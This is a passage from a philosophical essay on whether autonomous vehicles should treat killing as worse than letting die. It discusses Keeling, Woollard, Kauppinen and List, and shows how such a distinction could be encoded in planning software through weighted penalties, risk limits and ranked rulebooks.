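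Engineers could not settle these cases just by asking the public. The psychologist Fiery Cushman and his colleagues found evidence that people's moral opinion of an act affects whether they describe it as doing or allowing harm. If people call a manoeuvre "killing" partly because they disapprove of it, the label cannot independently explain why the manoeuvre is wrong.

### Whether imagined cases are good evidence

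Himmelreich doubts that AVs will face trolley-style choices. As Keeling reports the point, a car is unlikely to face such a dilemma when it is going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision, and at speeds where a dilemma could arise, it is unlikely to have enough control to choose its victims.

Keeling answers that a case can be relevant even if it never happens. The Ideal Gas Law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still describes the behavior of many real gases. Trolley cases similarly leave out complications to show how one feature of an act affects its permissibility. Keeling thinks we should expect that feature to matter in real acts that share it, unless we have good reason to believe real cases are radically different.

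One weakness of the comparison is that physicists can measure real gases to find out when the law fails, while philosophers can only compare a principle with other moral judgements. Kagan's reply to Rachels and Kamm's similar view, that a property can have different effects in different contexts, raise another difficulty. If the difference between killing and letting die can matter in Foot's rescue story but not in Rachels's bathroom case, it might also not matter in some crashes. Keeling writes that a property is either morally relevant or not, which is too simple if its effect depends on context. The best evidence will therefore come from cases that resemble traffic, such as the trapped man on the road, rather than from hospital cases.

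Real crashes also involve risk, and Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies that a car still has to compare possible outcomes before it can weigh them by their probability, and that trolley cases can help us decide what makes one outcome worse than another. One outcome can be worse because the car kills a pedestrian instead of letting her die.

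This is a good reply, but it doesn't establish when merely exposing someone to risk is wrong. Lillehammer reports that Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless treat imposing a risk as a harm in itself and think innocent people have a right not to be put at risk, though other considerations can defeat that right. On this view, tiny risks must be easy to justify, because otherwise all driving would be wrong.

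A more pessimistic possibility is that the trolley problem has gone unsolved for so long because no principle explains the usual verdicts, which may respond to things that do not matter morally. If people condemned pushing a man off a bridge but approved of dropping him through a trapdoor, for example, their reactions would seem a poor guide to right and wrong. Lillehammer reports that the psychologist Joshua Greene thinks research on trolley dilemmas has exposed patterns in moral thought that cannot withstand scrutiny.

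Research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky adds to the worry. They asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One plan would certainly save 200. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Seventy-two per cent chose the first plan when told that it would save 200 people, but only 22 per cent did when told that 400 would die. Critics suspect that killing seems worse than letting die for a similar reason, because people mind a loss more than a missed gain.

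Kamm responds with a case in which everyone stands to lose. Poisonous snakes will soon overrun the town, and you are driving five healthy people to hospital for an antidote. You can get there in time only by driving over a healthy man who is blocking the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view that driving over him seems wrong, although the five have as much to lose as he does. Her example answers the suggestion about losses and gains, but it relies on another intuition about a case, so it will not persuade anyone who distrusts all such intuitions.

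Designers who share this distrust should rely more on general moral judgements, which support the distinction between killing and letting die better than they support Kamm's principle. Quinn and Woollard defend the distinction by appealing to people's authority over their own bodies. The distinction also explains why sending poisoned food to a starving country is worse than failing to send any. Kamm's principle depends much more on fine contrasts between trolley cases. The broad distinction is a safer starting point, although Keeling recommends Kamm's principle as the sort of consideration that should inform the design of AVs.

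### How much the reason weighs

Few defenders of the distinction treat it as absolute. Foot explicitly declines to conclude that we may never kill one person to help others, whatever the balance of good and evil. The reason against killing could be outweighed or weakened in several ways:

- *Numbers.* Someone who would not drive over one man to save five might do so to save a thousand.
- *The size of the harm.* Bruising one person is much easier to justify than killing him.
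- *The source of the danger.* It may be easier to justify harming someone who threatens others, even innocently, than a person who has nothing to do with the danger.
- *Diverting a threat.* Pushing a runaway vehicle towards fewer people may be permissible when creating a new danger would not be.
- *A death that will happen anyway.* Foot thinks it reasonable to kill a person who is certain to die with the others if this is the only way to save anyone.

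German judges rejected the last of these arguments in their ruling on hijacked aircraft. Foot herself warns that such certainty is rare in real life. She mentions two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy to stay alive and were rescued soon afterwards. An AV would have even less reason for confidence after observing a skid for a fraction of a second.

Uncertainty usually strengthens the case against killing. If an AV rams a motorcyclist at speed, he will very probably die. If it brakes instead, he might regain control or the pedestrians might jump clear. Suppose ramming him has a 90 per cent chance of killing him, while braking gives each of three pedestrians a 20 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the AV rams him and 0.6 if it brakes, so even a program designed only to minimise expected deaths should brake.

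The distinction affects the decision when intervening would save at least as many people as it would kill. If the AV could save one pedestrian only by killing one rider, Tooley would see no moral difference between ramming and braking, but someone who accepts step 1 would want the car to brake. Giving the distinction any weight is enough to settle this case, and many survey participants also preferred the car to stay on course when the numbers were equal. Whether the car should still brake when ramming would save five people depends on how much weight the distinction has, which Keeling's argument leaves open.

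## Whether the difference carries over from people to machines

Keeling bases a claim about software on a claim about people, that killing is harder to justify than letting die. Woollard (2023), in *The New Trolley Problem*, accepts the claim about people but doubts that the claim about software follows directly from it. In a trolley case, a person chooses whether to turn the trolley. When an AV swerves, the machine carries out the manoeuvre, and the engineers, owners and regulators made their choices long before. Woollard thinks we cannot simply assume that designing a machine to do harm has the same moral significance as doing harm oneself.

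This doubt comes from Woollard, who has written a book defending the distinction. One part of that defence concerns the people an act might harm, and another concerns the person who might have to help. The two parts do not apply equally well when a computer does the driving.

### What the distinction protects

*If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) begins with two stories about Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital at once. In one, a boulder blocks his road, and he pushes it down a slope, where it kills a trapped man called Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late, so he drives on. Most people think that Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder, even though in both stories Victor dies and Bob could prevent this only by giving up his own life.

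The two stories show the two ways of intruding on what belongs to someone. When Bob pushes the boulder, he *causally imposes* on Victor by affecting Victor's body against his wishes. A rule that Bob must stop the boulder would *normatively impose* on Bob by making his body or his car available for Victor's use. A woman's laptop is not really hers if anyone may use it at will, or if she has to type out strangers' work on it whenever this would help them more than it would burden her. Constraints against doing harm protect people from the first kind of imposition, and permissions to allow harm protect them from the second. Neither protection is absolute, and someone at the scene of an emergency may have to make a substantial sacrifice.

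Woollard also gives a test for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it. A person does harm if an unbroken chain of *substantial facts* links her behaviour to the harm. "The boulder rolled down the hill" is a substantial fact, while "nothing stood in the boulder's way" is normally just a background condition. Ownership can make a difference. If Bob's own car is in the boulder's path and he drives it away, he merely allows the boulder to kill Victor. If the car is Victor's, Bob does harm, because he removes protection that belonged to Victor.

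Other philosophers base the whole moral difference on either the victim or the agent. Foot and Quinn, as Woollard reads them, appeal to the victim's rights, whereas Samuel Scheffler argues that people need the distinction to understand themselves as agents who are subject to norms. The choice affects whether the difference carries over to AVs, because the people an AV might hit are human but its driver is not.

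### Why a pedestrian should keep her protection

A pedestrian's body belongs to her whether a person or a computer is driving towards her. But the constraint against doing harm protects her only from other agents. If lightning strikes her, her rights aren't violated, so it matters whether an AV is more like a driver or more like lightning.

As Woollard summarises their chapter *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves place events on a continuum from the intentional acts of a full moral agent to natural disasters such as lightning strikes, with autonomous machines closer to the disasters. They argue that an agent must act for reasons, which requires beliefs or desires, and that these require consciousness, which machines lack, at least for the near future. A machine therefore has no duties, and we can morally assess only the results of its behaviour.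 On their view, the best world would be one in which machines behaved as *consequentialists*, always producing the best available outcome, so an AV would kill one person to save two.

It does not follow that engineers may build a consequentialist robot, because the people who create robots are moral agents even if the robots are not, as *Robot Ethics 2.0* explains in The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book that contains the chapter. Talbot and his co-authors find it hard to see why deploying a machine that will kill a woman called Agatha is less wrong than killing her. But they also argue that certain kinds of uncertainty can make it permissible to build a consequentialist robot. Which kinds these are matters a great deal for AVs, since the engineers who write the software never know whom a car will hit.

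Woollard answers with two cases. In *Hospital Trolley*, a trolley is taking a passenger to hospital when its driver sees someone trapped on the track. If he stops, the passenger will die, and if he continues, the trolley will crush the trapped person. In *Hospital Driverless Car*, an AV is taking a passenger to hospital down a road too narrow for it to swerve, and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. Woollard thinks that both vehicles must stop. The best explanation of why the driver must stop is that he would do harm by continuing, and the simplest explanation for the AV is that it would too. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a shorter piece for general readers, Woollard concludes that there has to be some constraint against AVs doing harm, though its precise form is unsettled.

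Exactly one person dies whether or not the AV stops, so a program that only counted deaths would have no basis for requiring the car to stop. A consequentialist might reply that the pedestrian's death is certain while the passenger could survive longer than the doctors expect, or that people would be afraid to walk in a city where cars could run them over on the way to hospital. The first reply fails if we stipulate that both deaths are certain, and both replies get weaker if the car is carrying five dying patients instead of one. Anyone who thinks the car must still stop has good reason to accept the constraint.

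### Doing harm through an object

If the AV is not an agent, perhaps a person does harm through it. Quinn's train passenger does harm through inaction when he lets the train run someone over so that he can reach his destination. Woollard discusses *Rescue III*, a case from Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) in which the passenger has a better motive. He is on his way to save five people from imminent death and will be too late if he pulls the cord to stop the train. Quinn thinks the man still does harm by leaving the cord alone, because the train is under his control and he intends it to keep going for the sake of the five.

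Woollard argues that control and intention are not enough to make a failure to act count as doing harm. In *Rolling Log*, someone sees a log rolling down a hill towards his enemy. He could put a large stone in its path, but he wants his enemy to get hurt, so he does nothing. He may be acting very badly, yet he seems to allow the harm rather than do it. Quinn could perhaps reply that being able to block a log is different from controlling it in the way that a passenger with a brake cord controls a train.

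Woollard's other counterexample is harder to answer and more relevant to traffic. A car skids towards a pedestrian, and the driver is too distracted or too scared to swerve. He does not intend the car to hit anyone, but we would still say that he did harm. If doing harm required intention, hardly any death caused by an AV would count as harm that a person did, since engineers do not want their cars to hit people.

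Woollard suggests that the driver does harm because we treat his car as an extension of his body. This fits the example, but it does not explain why we are right to treat it that way. Woollard thinks long experience has taught us to recognise who is responsible for an ordinary vehicle's behaviour, even though we cannot always state the principles.

Nobody stands in quite the same relation to an AV. The passenger chose the destination, the owner sent the car out, and the manufacturer's engineers shaped how it drives. Woollard thinks that if AVs are not agents, there may be no single correct view of who does the harm, and society may need a convention about who counts as doing what the car does. Society could also treat the car itself as an agent for this purpose, even if no person does harm through it.

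Woollard argues that such a convention would legitimately extend the constraint, though it might seem to be a mere pretence. A right against rain clouds would be meaningless, and a right that other people protect us from rain clouds would give us authority over their bodies. A right against AVs has neither problem, presumably because people can design AVs to respect it.

The best convention may depend on how companies build the cars. Woollard reports Nyholm's view that a machine acts under people's supervision if they can adjust its settings and switch it off, and that we can then hold them responsible much as we hold a manager responsible for a team. This view would not cover a car that nobody could supervise.

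### Whether an AV could be a moral agent

Society would not need a convention if AVs really were moral agents. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares AI systems with companies and argues that they could be. He defines an *intentional agent* as something that has representations of how things are and how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Economists explain what a firm does by attributing beliefs and goals to the firm itself, and List thinks that if we can't explain something's behaviour without doing this, we have provisional grounds to believe it really is an agent.

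To be responsible, an agent must also be able to make moral judgements and respond to them, and have the relevant information and control over its choices. List wrote in 2021 that existing AI systems might not yet meet these conditions, but he saw no reason why electronic hardware should prevent an AI system from meeting them.

List and Talbot's group agree that machines in the near future will probably not be conscious. But Talbot's group thinks something has to be conscious to have beliefs, while List thinks it is enough that beliefs explain its behaviour. If List is right and engineers build an AV that makes moral judgements, Woollard thinks the constraint against doing harm would apply to it straightforwardly.

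List also thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems themselves, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his article, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given that it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Making someone legally responsible would still leave Woollard's question open, because an insurer that agrees to pay for every death an AV causes has not itself killed anyone.

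### Why an empty car may have to help

Keeling thought it too demanding to require an AV to ram a skidding motorcyclist to save a crowd. Woollard replies that "too demanding" is a strange complaint if the worry is about the motorcyclist, since we would then say that ramming him was wrong. The complaint suggests concern for whoever has to do the ramming. Woollard therefore sets aside whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible and asks whether, if it were, a regulator could require an empty AV to do it.

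A human driver would have a strong case for refusing, because she would have to use her own body to save others. An empty car has no body that belongs to it in this way. According to Woollard, List thinks an unconscious machine can have rights only if its having them serves the interests of beings who matter in themselves. It's hard to see whose interests we would serve by giving a car the right to let people die.

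The requirement to program AVs to intervene also doesn't give others the use of the programmers' bodies. Programmers have to program some response to emergencies anyway, and programming "intervene" need not be more work than programming "do not intervene". The owner might lose the car, but Woollard thinks our permission to withhold property is much weaker than our permission to withhold our bodies, and depends more on social rules about what people may own and on what terms. A society could make preventing traffic deaths whenever possible a condition of letting companies put AVs on the road.

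Woollard says the requirement would still be too demanding in two circumstances. If people disagreed sharply about whether intervening was permissible, a programmer or owner might face blame or prosecution for an unjust killing. It might also be too difficult to make a car intervene in the right cases without making it behave badly in others. This is a serious problem in the motorcyclist case, since a car programmed to ram people to save a crowd could misclassify an ordinary wobble as a fatal skid.

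Even without the objection about demandingness, it does not follow that an AV should ram the rider, because his body still belongs to him. The argument works best when the car can help without harming anyone. Suppose a lorry's brakes have failed and an empty AV could stop it by driving into its path, at no serious risk to the lorry's driver. A human driver may keep clear to save her own life. An AV that kept clear would be protecting only property, and if the law had settled who pays for the damage, there would be little justification for keeping clear.

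### When someone is inside

The lorry case changes if the AV is carrying a passenger. Woollard points out that the car drives in front of the lorry with the passenger inside, and she doesn't have to do anything during the emergency. It is therefore misleading to describe this as making passengers sacrifice themselves for strangers, which would seem too demanding.

Woollard concludes that the driver's permission to allow harm becomes, for a passenger, a constraint on what others may do. A human driver is permitted not to make her body available for other people's use, which protects her from having to help them. A passenger instead needs protection from harm, in the form of a constraint against others endangering her by using the vehicle she is in.

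This constraint resembles the ideas behind the doctrine of double effect. Woollard compares the passenger with a variation on the footbridge case, in which the person on the bridge is inside a large metal sphere. Someone pushes the sphere onto the track, and its weight stops the trolley. The person's own weight contributes nothing, so his death is arguably a side effect rather than a means of saving the five. Yet pushing him seems hardly more acceptable than pushing the large man. If so, people need protection from others using whatever they are travelling in, as well as from others using their bodies.

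The table applies Woollard's account to the lorry and to Hospital Driverless Car. For the empty car, the errand in the middle column might be to deliver urgent medicine.

| Vehicle | Running over a trapped pedestrian to save someone else | Driving into the lorry's path to save strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a human driver | Wrong, because the driver would do harm | Optional if it would probably kill her, because her body is her own |
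| Empty AV | Wrong, if the constraint extends to AVs | Could be a condition of using the road |
| AV with a passenger | Wrong, if the constraint extends to AVs | Wrong if it would probably kill the passenger, unless she has agreed |

A driver is permitted to protect herself, but she may give up that permission and heroically drive in front of the lorry. An AV is under a constraint not to sacrifice its passenger, though she could perhaps agree to the risk beforehand. A clause in a taxi app's terms would be poor evidence of such an agreement, for much the same reason that German judges refused to treat boarding a plane as consent to being shot down.

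### Users who create the risk

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen (2020) would give passengers less protection when the danger comes from their own car. He argues that by choosing to do something risky, people can become *liable* to harm, meaning they lose their right against it, even if they don't deserve the harm and aren't to blame for it.

In Kauppinen's main example, three students race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath, where a man is walking back to work. He thinks she must not do this, even though three people may die instead of one, because the students' recklessness created the danger. He then imagines three marathon runners who end up in front of a car because of a misleading sign. They had every reason to believe the road was closed to traffic, so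 they keep their rights, and the driver should steer towards the one person on the other side.

On Kauppinen's account, someone is at least minimally responsible for a risky situation if she could have known that her action might lead to it, could have done something else at reasonable cost, and acted voluntarily. He applies this to Jerry, who keeps his AV in perfect condition. Freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, and it can avoid her only by going into a ravine. The argument that the car should choose the ravine runs roughly as follows:

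1. Jerry chose to travel by car, knowing that cars sometimes endanger people, so he is liable to a small degree.
2. Janey is not liable at all.
3. A third party who can direct a danger towards either of two people must, other things being equal, direct it towards the one who is liable.
4. The programmer is a third party.
5. So the programmer must make sure that the car, by default, directs the danger, or most of it, towards Jerry.

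If Jerry were driving an ordinary car, he might be allowed to let it hit Janey, because morality may not require people to give up their own lives. Kauppinen leaves this open. That reason does not apply to a programmer, whose own life is not at stake. Kauppinen therefore agrees with Woollard that a driver's permission does not automatically pass to a car. He adds that an AV could reflect Jerry's low liability by using a lottery, perhaps with a four-in-five chance of risking his life and a one-in-five chance of risking Janey's.

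Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that a user whose AV crashes acted no differently from other users and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may free Jerry from blame but not from liability, because somebody has to bear the danger and he knowingly took the chance of creating it. This reply is reasonable for an adult with a choice, but a child whose parents put her in the car did not act voluntarily, and a disabled passenger may have no other way to travel. Neither would be liable under Kauppinen's own conditions, so a rule that always favoured the person outside would sometimes treat passengers unjustly.

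Kauppinen accepts that cars cannot judge liability well. To tell the students from the marathon runners, a driver has to understand what they were thinking, and he believes that near-future AVs could not do this. He suggests that human drivers might take over where collisions with people are likely, although a driverless taxi would have nobody to do so. He admits that having humans take over would probably cause more accidents overall.

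Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters but thinks Kauppinen's account may be too simple. It also seems relevant that an ordinary driver would count as *killing* the bystander, and perhaps we would say the same of an AV's user partly because he put the risk on the road. Their conclusions about passengers are compatible because they concern different dangers. A car may have to put its passenger at risk to avoid killing Janey, whom the car itself is endangering, without having to do the same to stop somebody else's lorry.

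### New distinctions and the claim that opinion does not matter

Woollard ends by suggesting that we may be negotiating new moral distinctions for AVs rather than discovering how the old ones apply. This seems to cast doubt on Keeling's claim that the reason to distinguish killing from letting die has weight whether or not society accepts the principle. If society helps decide what counts as killing by an AV, that reason appears to depend on society.

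What counts as doing harm depends to some extent on society, but Woollard denies that this makes the constraint against doing harm any less real. We already count a driver as doing harm when his car does, and this may itself be partly a convention, one so familiar that we no longer notice it. Driving on the left in Britain is a clearer example of a convention, but a driver who keeps right still wrongs the people she endangers, even if she thinks the rule is silly. The convention determines how she must drive to avoid endangering people, but it is not the source of her reason not to endanger them.

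Keeling's claim still holds in this form for the trapped pedestrian. Her authority over her body does not depend on public opinion, and it gives society a reason to adopt *some* convention that forbids AVs to run her over. A society that treated being run over by an AV as mere misfortune would be making a moral mistake. The claim is weaker for the empty car and the lorry. One country might require empty cars to intervene, with compensation for their owners, while another might let owners keep their cars out of other people's emergencies. Both rules could be reasonable, and the difference between killing and letting die among human beings would not tell engineers which one to follow.

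This partly supports Himmelreich's position, because a convention has to bind everyone on the road. A manufacturer can't decide by itself that nobody counts as doing what its cars do. Lawmakers would have to choose the convention, and people who disagreed would be entitled to a fair procedure. But lawmakers would need moral reasons for preferring one convention to another, and Woollard counts a convention's moral implications among the grounds for choosing it.

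The word "killing" then cannot serve as an independent premise, just as it cannot when people apply it to acts they already disapprove of. Lawmakers have to appeal to whatever justified the classification, such as the victim's claim to her own body. Keeling argues that software should reflect the difference between killing and letting die. His argument therefore needs another premise that explains why the difference matters and remains true when nobody is driving.

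## How a moral distinction could enter the software

Even if lawmakers have settled what counts as a killing by an AV, and have a reason to treat it as worse than a death the car merely allows, engineers still have to turn that judgement into something a computer can use. They could give killing a larger penalty, forbid it, rank it above other harms, or train the software on suitable examples and rewards. These methods can produce different decisions in the same situation, especially when the risks are small, as they are in nearly all driving.

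### A price for killing

Keeling's expected-value model has room for the distinction. In its general form, the software has a *credence* cr(ωᵢ), or degree of confidence, in each possible world from ω₁ to ωₙ, and a *utility function* u gives the moral value of the outcome xᵢ that an action has in that world. The software picks the action with the highest total of

cr(ω₁)u(x₁) + cr(ω₂)u(x₂) + … + cr(ωₙ)u(xₙ).

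Keeling uses "outcome" in a broad sense that includes how the result came about, because a model that considered only who lives and who dies could not distinguish killing from letting die. The car killing a pedestrian is then a different outcome from the car failing to block a lorry that kills her, and u can give the two outcomes different values.

Penalties, which the software tries to keep low, are easier to work with. Let a death that the car allows carry a penalty of 1 and a killing a penalty of k. If k is 1, the distinction has no weight, and if k is 3, one killing counts as much as three allowed deaths.

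In Keeling's motorcyclist case, a rider is skidding towards a crowd, which we can suppose is five pedestrians. If the AV brakes, the rider survives and each pedestrian has a 0.8 chance of dying, so the expected harm is 5 × 0.8 = 4.0. If the AV accelerates into the rider, it has a 0.9 chance of killing him and each pedestrian still has a 0.1 chance of dying, so the expected harm is 0.9k + 0.5, where k is the weight given to killing the rider. The AV accelerates only if 0.9k + 0.5 is less than 4.0, so k must be below about 3.9.

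The AV's decision also depends on its predictions. If each pedestrian had a 0.5 chance of dying when the AV braked, the AV would intervene only if k were below about 2.2. An engineer who improves the software's forecasts can therefore change the decision without changing k.

A fixed k also implies that a large enough crowd always justifies killing the rider. With these probabilities and a k of 5, the AV brakes for a crowd of six and accelerates for a crowd of seven. This is consistent with the views of philosophers such as Foot, who do not treat the distinction as absolute, but it goes further than Keeling's verdict. He says only that the AV *may* brake, whereas a program that picks the best action allows only one action unless two tie. Regulators could restore some choice by accepting any k within a range, so that two manufacturers could choose differently and both comply.

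In the second example, which is ordinary driving, an AV is approaching a crossing with a pedestrian at the kerb. Holding speed carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing her. Braking hard removes that risk but carries a two-in-a-million chance that a following car will hit the AV and kill its passenger. If the passenger's death counts as one the AV allows, the weighted risk is k millionths for holding speed and 2 millionths for braking, so the AV brakes if k is more than 2. If his death also counts as a killing, because the AV's braking set up the collision, the weighted risk of braking is 2k millionths and the AV never brakes, however large k is. Someone therefore has to classify both deaths before the size of k can affect the AV's decision.

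The distinction's effect on total deaths is easier to see across a fleet. If AVs meet this situation a billion times a year, holding speed kills about 1,000 pedestrians and braking leads to the deaths of about 2,000 passengers. A regulator who sets k at 3 would have the cars brake, accepting 1,000 additional deaths a year so that the cars themselves kill fewer people. Someone who thinks a k of 5 is right for the skidding motorcyclist might still find this result hard to defend. She could use different weights for emergencies and ordinary driving, but she would need a moral reason for the difference and a definition of an emergency.

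### What risk adds

Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected in 2016 that real crashes, unlike trolley cases, involve risk, and Nyholm recalls that Noah Goodall published a similar objection the same year. In Keeling's model, this difference affects only the credences. The car assigns a credence of 1 to a single world in a trolley case and spreads its credence over many worlds on the road, but the utility function plays the same role in both.

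However, his formula itself rests on a moral assumption, that a risk is bad only in proportion to the harm that may follow. Suppose an AV is driving between a lorry and a small car. A collision with the lorry would be worse, so the AV can reduce the total expected harm by moving slightly towards the small car. Over millions of journeys, lorry drivers have fewer crashes and drivers of small cars have more. Drivers of small cars could reasonably complain that they face extra danger for other people's benefit, even though total harm has fallen.

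Keeling's broad notion of an outcome could include this complaint, since "she crashed after bearing more than her fair share of the risk" is a fact about how a result came about. But cases whose outcomes are certain cannot show how much such a fact should count. The philosophers Basl and Behrends point out in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that thought experiments can also be about risk. For instance, one could ask whether a bystander should pull a switch that has only an 80 per cent chance of diverting the trolley. The objection from risk therefore supports adding new cases rather than abandoning imagined cases altogether.

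Nyholm and Smids also objected that trolley cases leave out responsibility. Philosophy students often ask whether they would go to prison for pushing the man off the bridge, and their teachers tell them to ignore the question, but people have to address it after a real crash. Google admitted partial responsibility when its car hit a bus, while Tesla denied all responsibility for the death of a man whose car hit a truck while on autopilot. Keeling replies that the relevance of responsibility does not make the factors in trolley cases irrelevant. That is true, but the factors may interact. A rider who skids because he was racing might have a weaker claim against being rammed than one who hits a patch of oil. If so, a value of k that philosophers derived from cases with equally innocent people would be too high for him.

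### Small risks and strict prohibitions

Many people who think killing is worse than letting die regard killing as prohibited, rather than as a harm to be weighed against other harms. A designer can encode a prohibition as a *constraint*, which removes certain actions before the software compares the rest.

"Never kill anyone" is a usable constraint in a trolley case, but on the road almost every action has some chance of killing somebody. A constraint against any such chance would forbid the car to move, and often to stop as well. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that an AV has to accept some residual risk of collision to avoid what roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*.

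The obvious repair is to set a limit, so that the software rejects any action with more than, say, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing someone and then minimises deaths among the remaining actions. The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming that the passenger's death at the crossing counts as one the AV allows.

| How the software treats killing | Motorcyclist | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Same cost as letting die (k = 1) | Accelerate | Hold speed |
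| Three times the cost (k = 3) | Accelerate | Brake |
| Five times the cost (k = 5) | Brake | Brake |
| Limit of 1 in 10,000, then fewest deaths | Brake | Hold speed |
| Killing ranked above letting die | Brake | Brake |

Only the limit both spares the motorcyclist and avoids the additional deaths at the crossing. No value of k does both, because sparing him requires k to be at least 3.9 and holding speed requires it to be at most 2. People who object strongly to ramming but not to tiny risks may therefore prefer a limit.

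But it is unclear whether the limit should apply to a single action, a day's driving or a whole fleet. Suppose an AV passes 100 cyclists in a day, with a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing each. Every pass is well within the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the day's total risk is about 1 in 1,000. If designers apply the limit to the whole day, the AV has to stop after about ten cyclists, although the next pass is no more dangerous than the first. If they apply it to the whole fleet, no AV may drive at all. Applying it to single actions is also a problem. Planning software chooses a new trajectory many times a second, so an engineer could make almost any manoeuvre comply by dividing it into short enough steps.

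The limit also forbids an action that barely exceeds it, even if that action would save five people, while an action just below the limit may be acceptable for a small benefit. If every available action exceeds the limit, the constraint gives no guidance on which one to choose. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this second problem because their planner then compares risks.

Ranking killing above letting die avoids having to choose a number, but it makes small risks an even bigger problem. The software first minimises the chance of killing and considers the deaths it would allow only when that chance is the same for two actions. At the crossing, it would brake to remove a one-in-a-million risk of killing the pedestrian even if the passenger then had a one-in-ten chance of dying. Since two actions rarely have exactly the same chance of killing someone, the software would almost never consider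 the deaths it allows.

### Rulebooks

nuTonomy, a maker of self-driving cars, has used ranked rules on real cars. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method, which they developed at the company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule scores every possible course of events by how badly it violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A speed limit rule, for example, can count how long the car was speeding. A rule about hitting people can measure the energy that a collision transfers to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible.

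A *rulebook* ranks the rules by priority. One course of events is at least as good as another if, whenever it violates a rule more, it also violates a higher-ranked rule less. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, so a car may cross the line to avoid an obstacle.

Censi and colleagues tested how the ranking affects an unavoidable crash. They gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moving slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault than to avoiding those caused by somebody else, the planner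 stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

Under the second rulebook, the car accepts a harder impact to avoid being at fault, much as Gerdes recommends on the basis of traffic law. Because the ranking is strict, the car would also choose a severe crash caused by somebody else over a slight one that was its own fault. Being at fault is also different from killing, since the car hits another vehicle on both paths and, if people died, would plausibly have killed them either way.

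Nyholm reports Rebecca Davnall's argument that when a crash is unavoidable and the car is working normally, braking hard in a straight line is always the safest response. If so, a car would never have reason to choose a different victim. The nuTonomy test is an apparent counterexample, since swerving reduced the speed of impact, but the researchers had limited the car's braking to 3.5 metres per second squared. With twice that braking, it would have stopped in under 7 metres and hit nobody. The test is therefore only weak evidence that real cars will often face such a choice, though it is good evidence that rankings change what a planner does.

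Rulebooks can also combine ranks with weights. Engineers may merge two rules of equal rank into one by taking a weighted sum of their scores, with positive weights. If one rule counts killings and another counts allowed deaths, giving the first three times the weight of the second has the same result as a k of 3.

A rulebook can be incomplete, which is its most useful feature for a divided society. The people writing it can leave two rules unranked if they disagree about which should take priority or do not care. Censi and colleagues prove that later users can rank those rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any preference that the original rulebook established. A legislature could therefore rank a few rules about life and fault, and manufacturers could settle the rest. The researchers recommend something like this, with national or global regulation,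 rather than engineers, setting priorities about safety and liability after an informed public debate. NuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules in 2019, and the researchers estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

### What a weighted planner leaves out

The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues comes closer to Keeling's formula, since it adds up costs with adjustable weights. To estimate harm, the researchers fitted a formula to American crash data. It uses the masses and speeds of the two road users, the angle of the collision and the area of impact. The researchers deliberately left out age and sex.

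One of the planner's terms handles small risks in another way, by penalising the worst harm a trajectory could lead to, however unlikely. On its own, this term would penalise a remote chance of a fatal collision as heavily as a likely one. The researchers therefore shrink it by raising the harm, a number between 0 and 1, to a power of at least 1. This makes minor harms count for much less but leaves the greatest possible harm at 1, so the planner still depends on the term's weight to keep remote dangers from dominating.

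The planner gives less weight to the safety of people who are responsible for the danger. The size of this discount depends on whether they broke a traffic rule, how much danger their vehicles bring to the road, and how much freedom they had to act differently. It never reaches 100 per cent, because the planner would then ignore their safety completely.

A modest discount for responsibility could reverse the decision about the motorcyclist. With a k of 5, the expected harm from accelerating is 5.0, so the AV brakes. If the rider's responsibility reduces the weight given to his death by 30 per cent, the expected harm from accelerating falls to 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.5 = 3.65, below the 4.0 for braking, and the AV rams him. Yet Geisslinger and colleagues concede that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for her life, and it would have similar trouble distinguishing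 a racer from a rider who hit some oil. They also left responsibility out of their tests, because the simulated road users did not react to the AV.

Those tests covered 2,000 scenarios, with equal weights for the remaining principles. The researchers compared their planner with a selfish one that considered only the AV's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less danger, while the AV's own risk was similar. The simulated crashes were less conclusive. There were few of them, and pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm under both planners.

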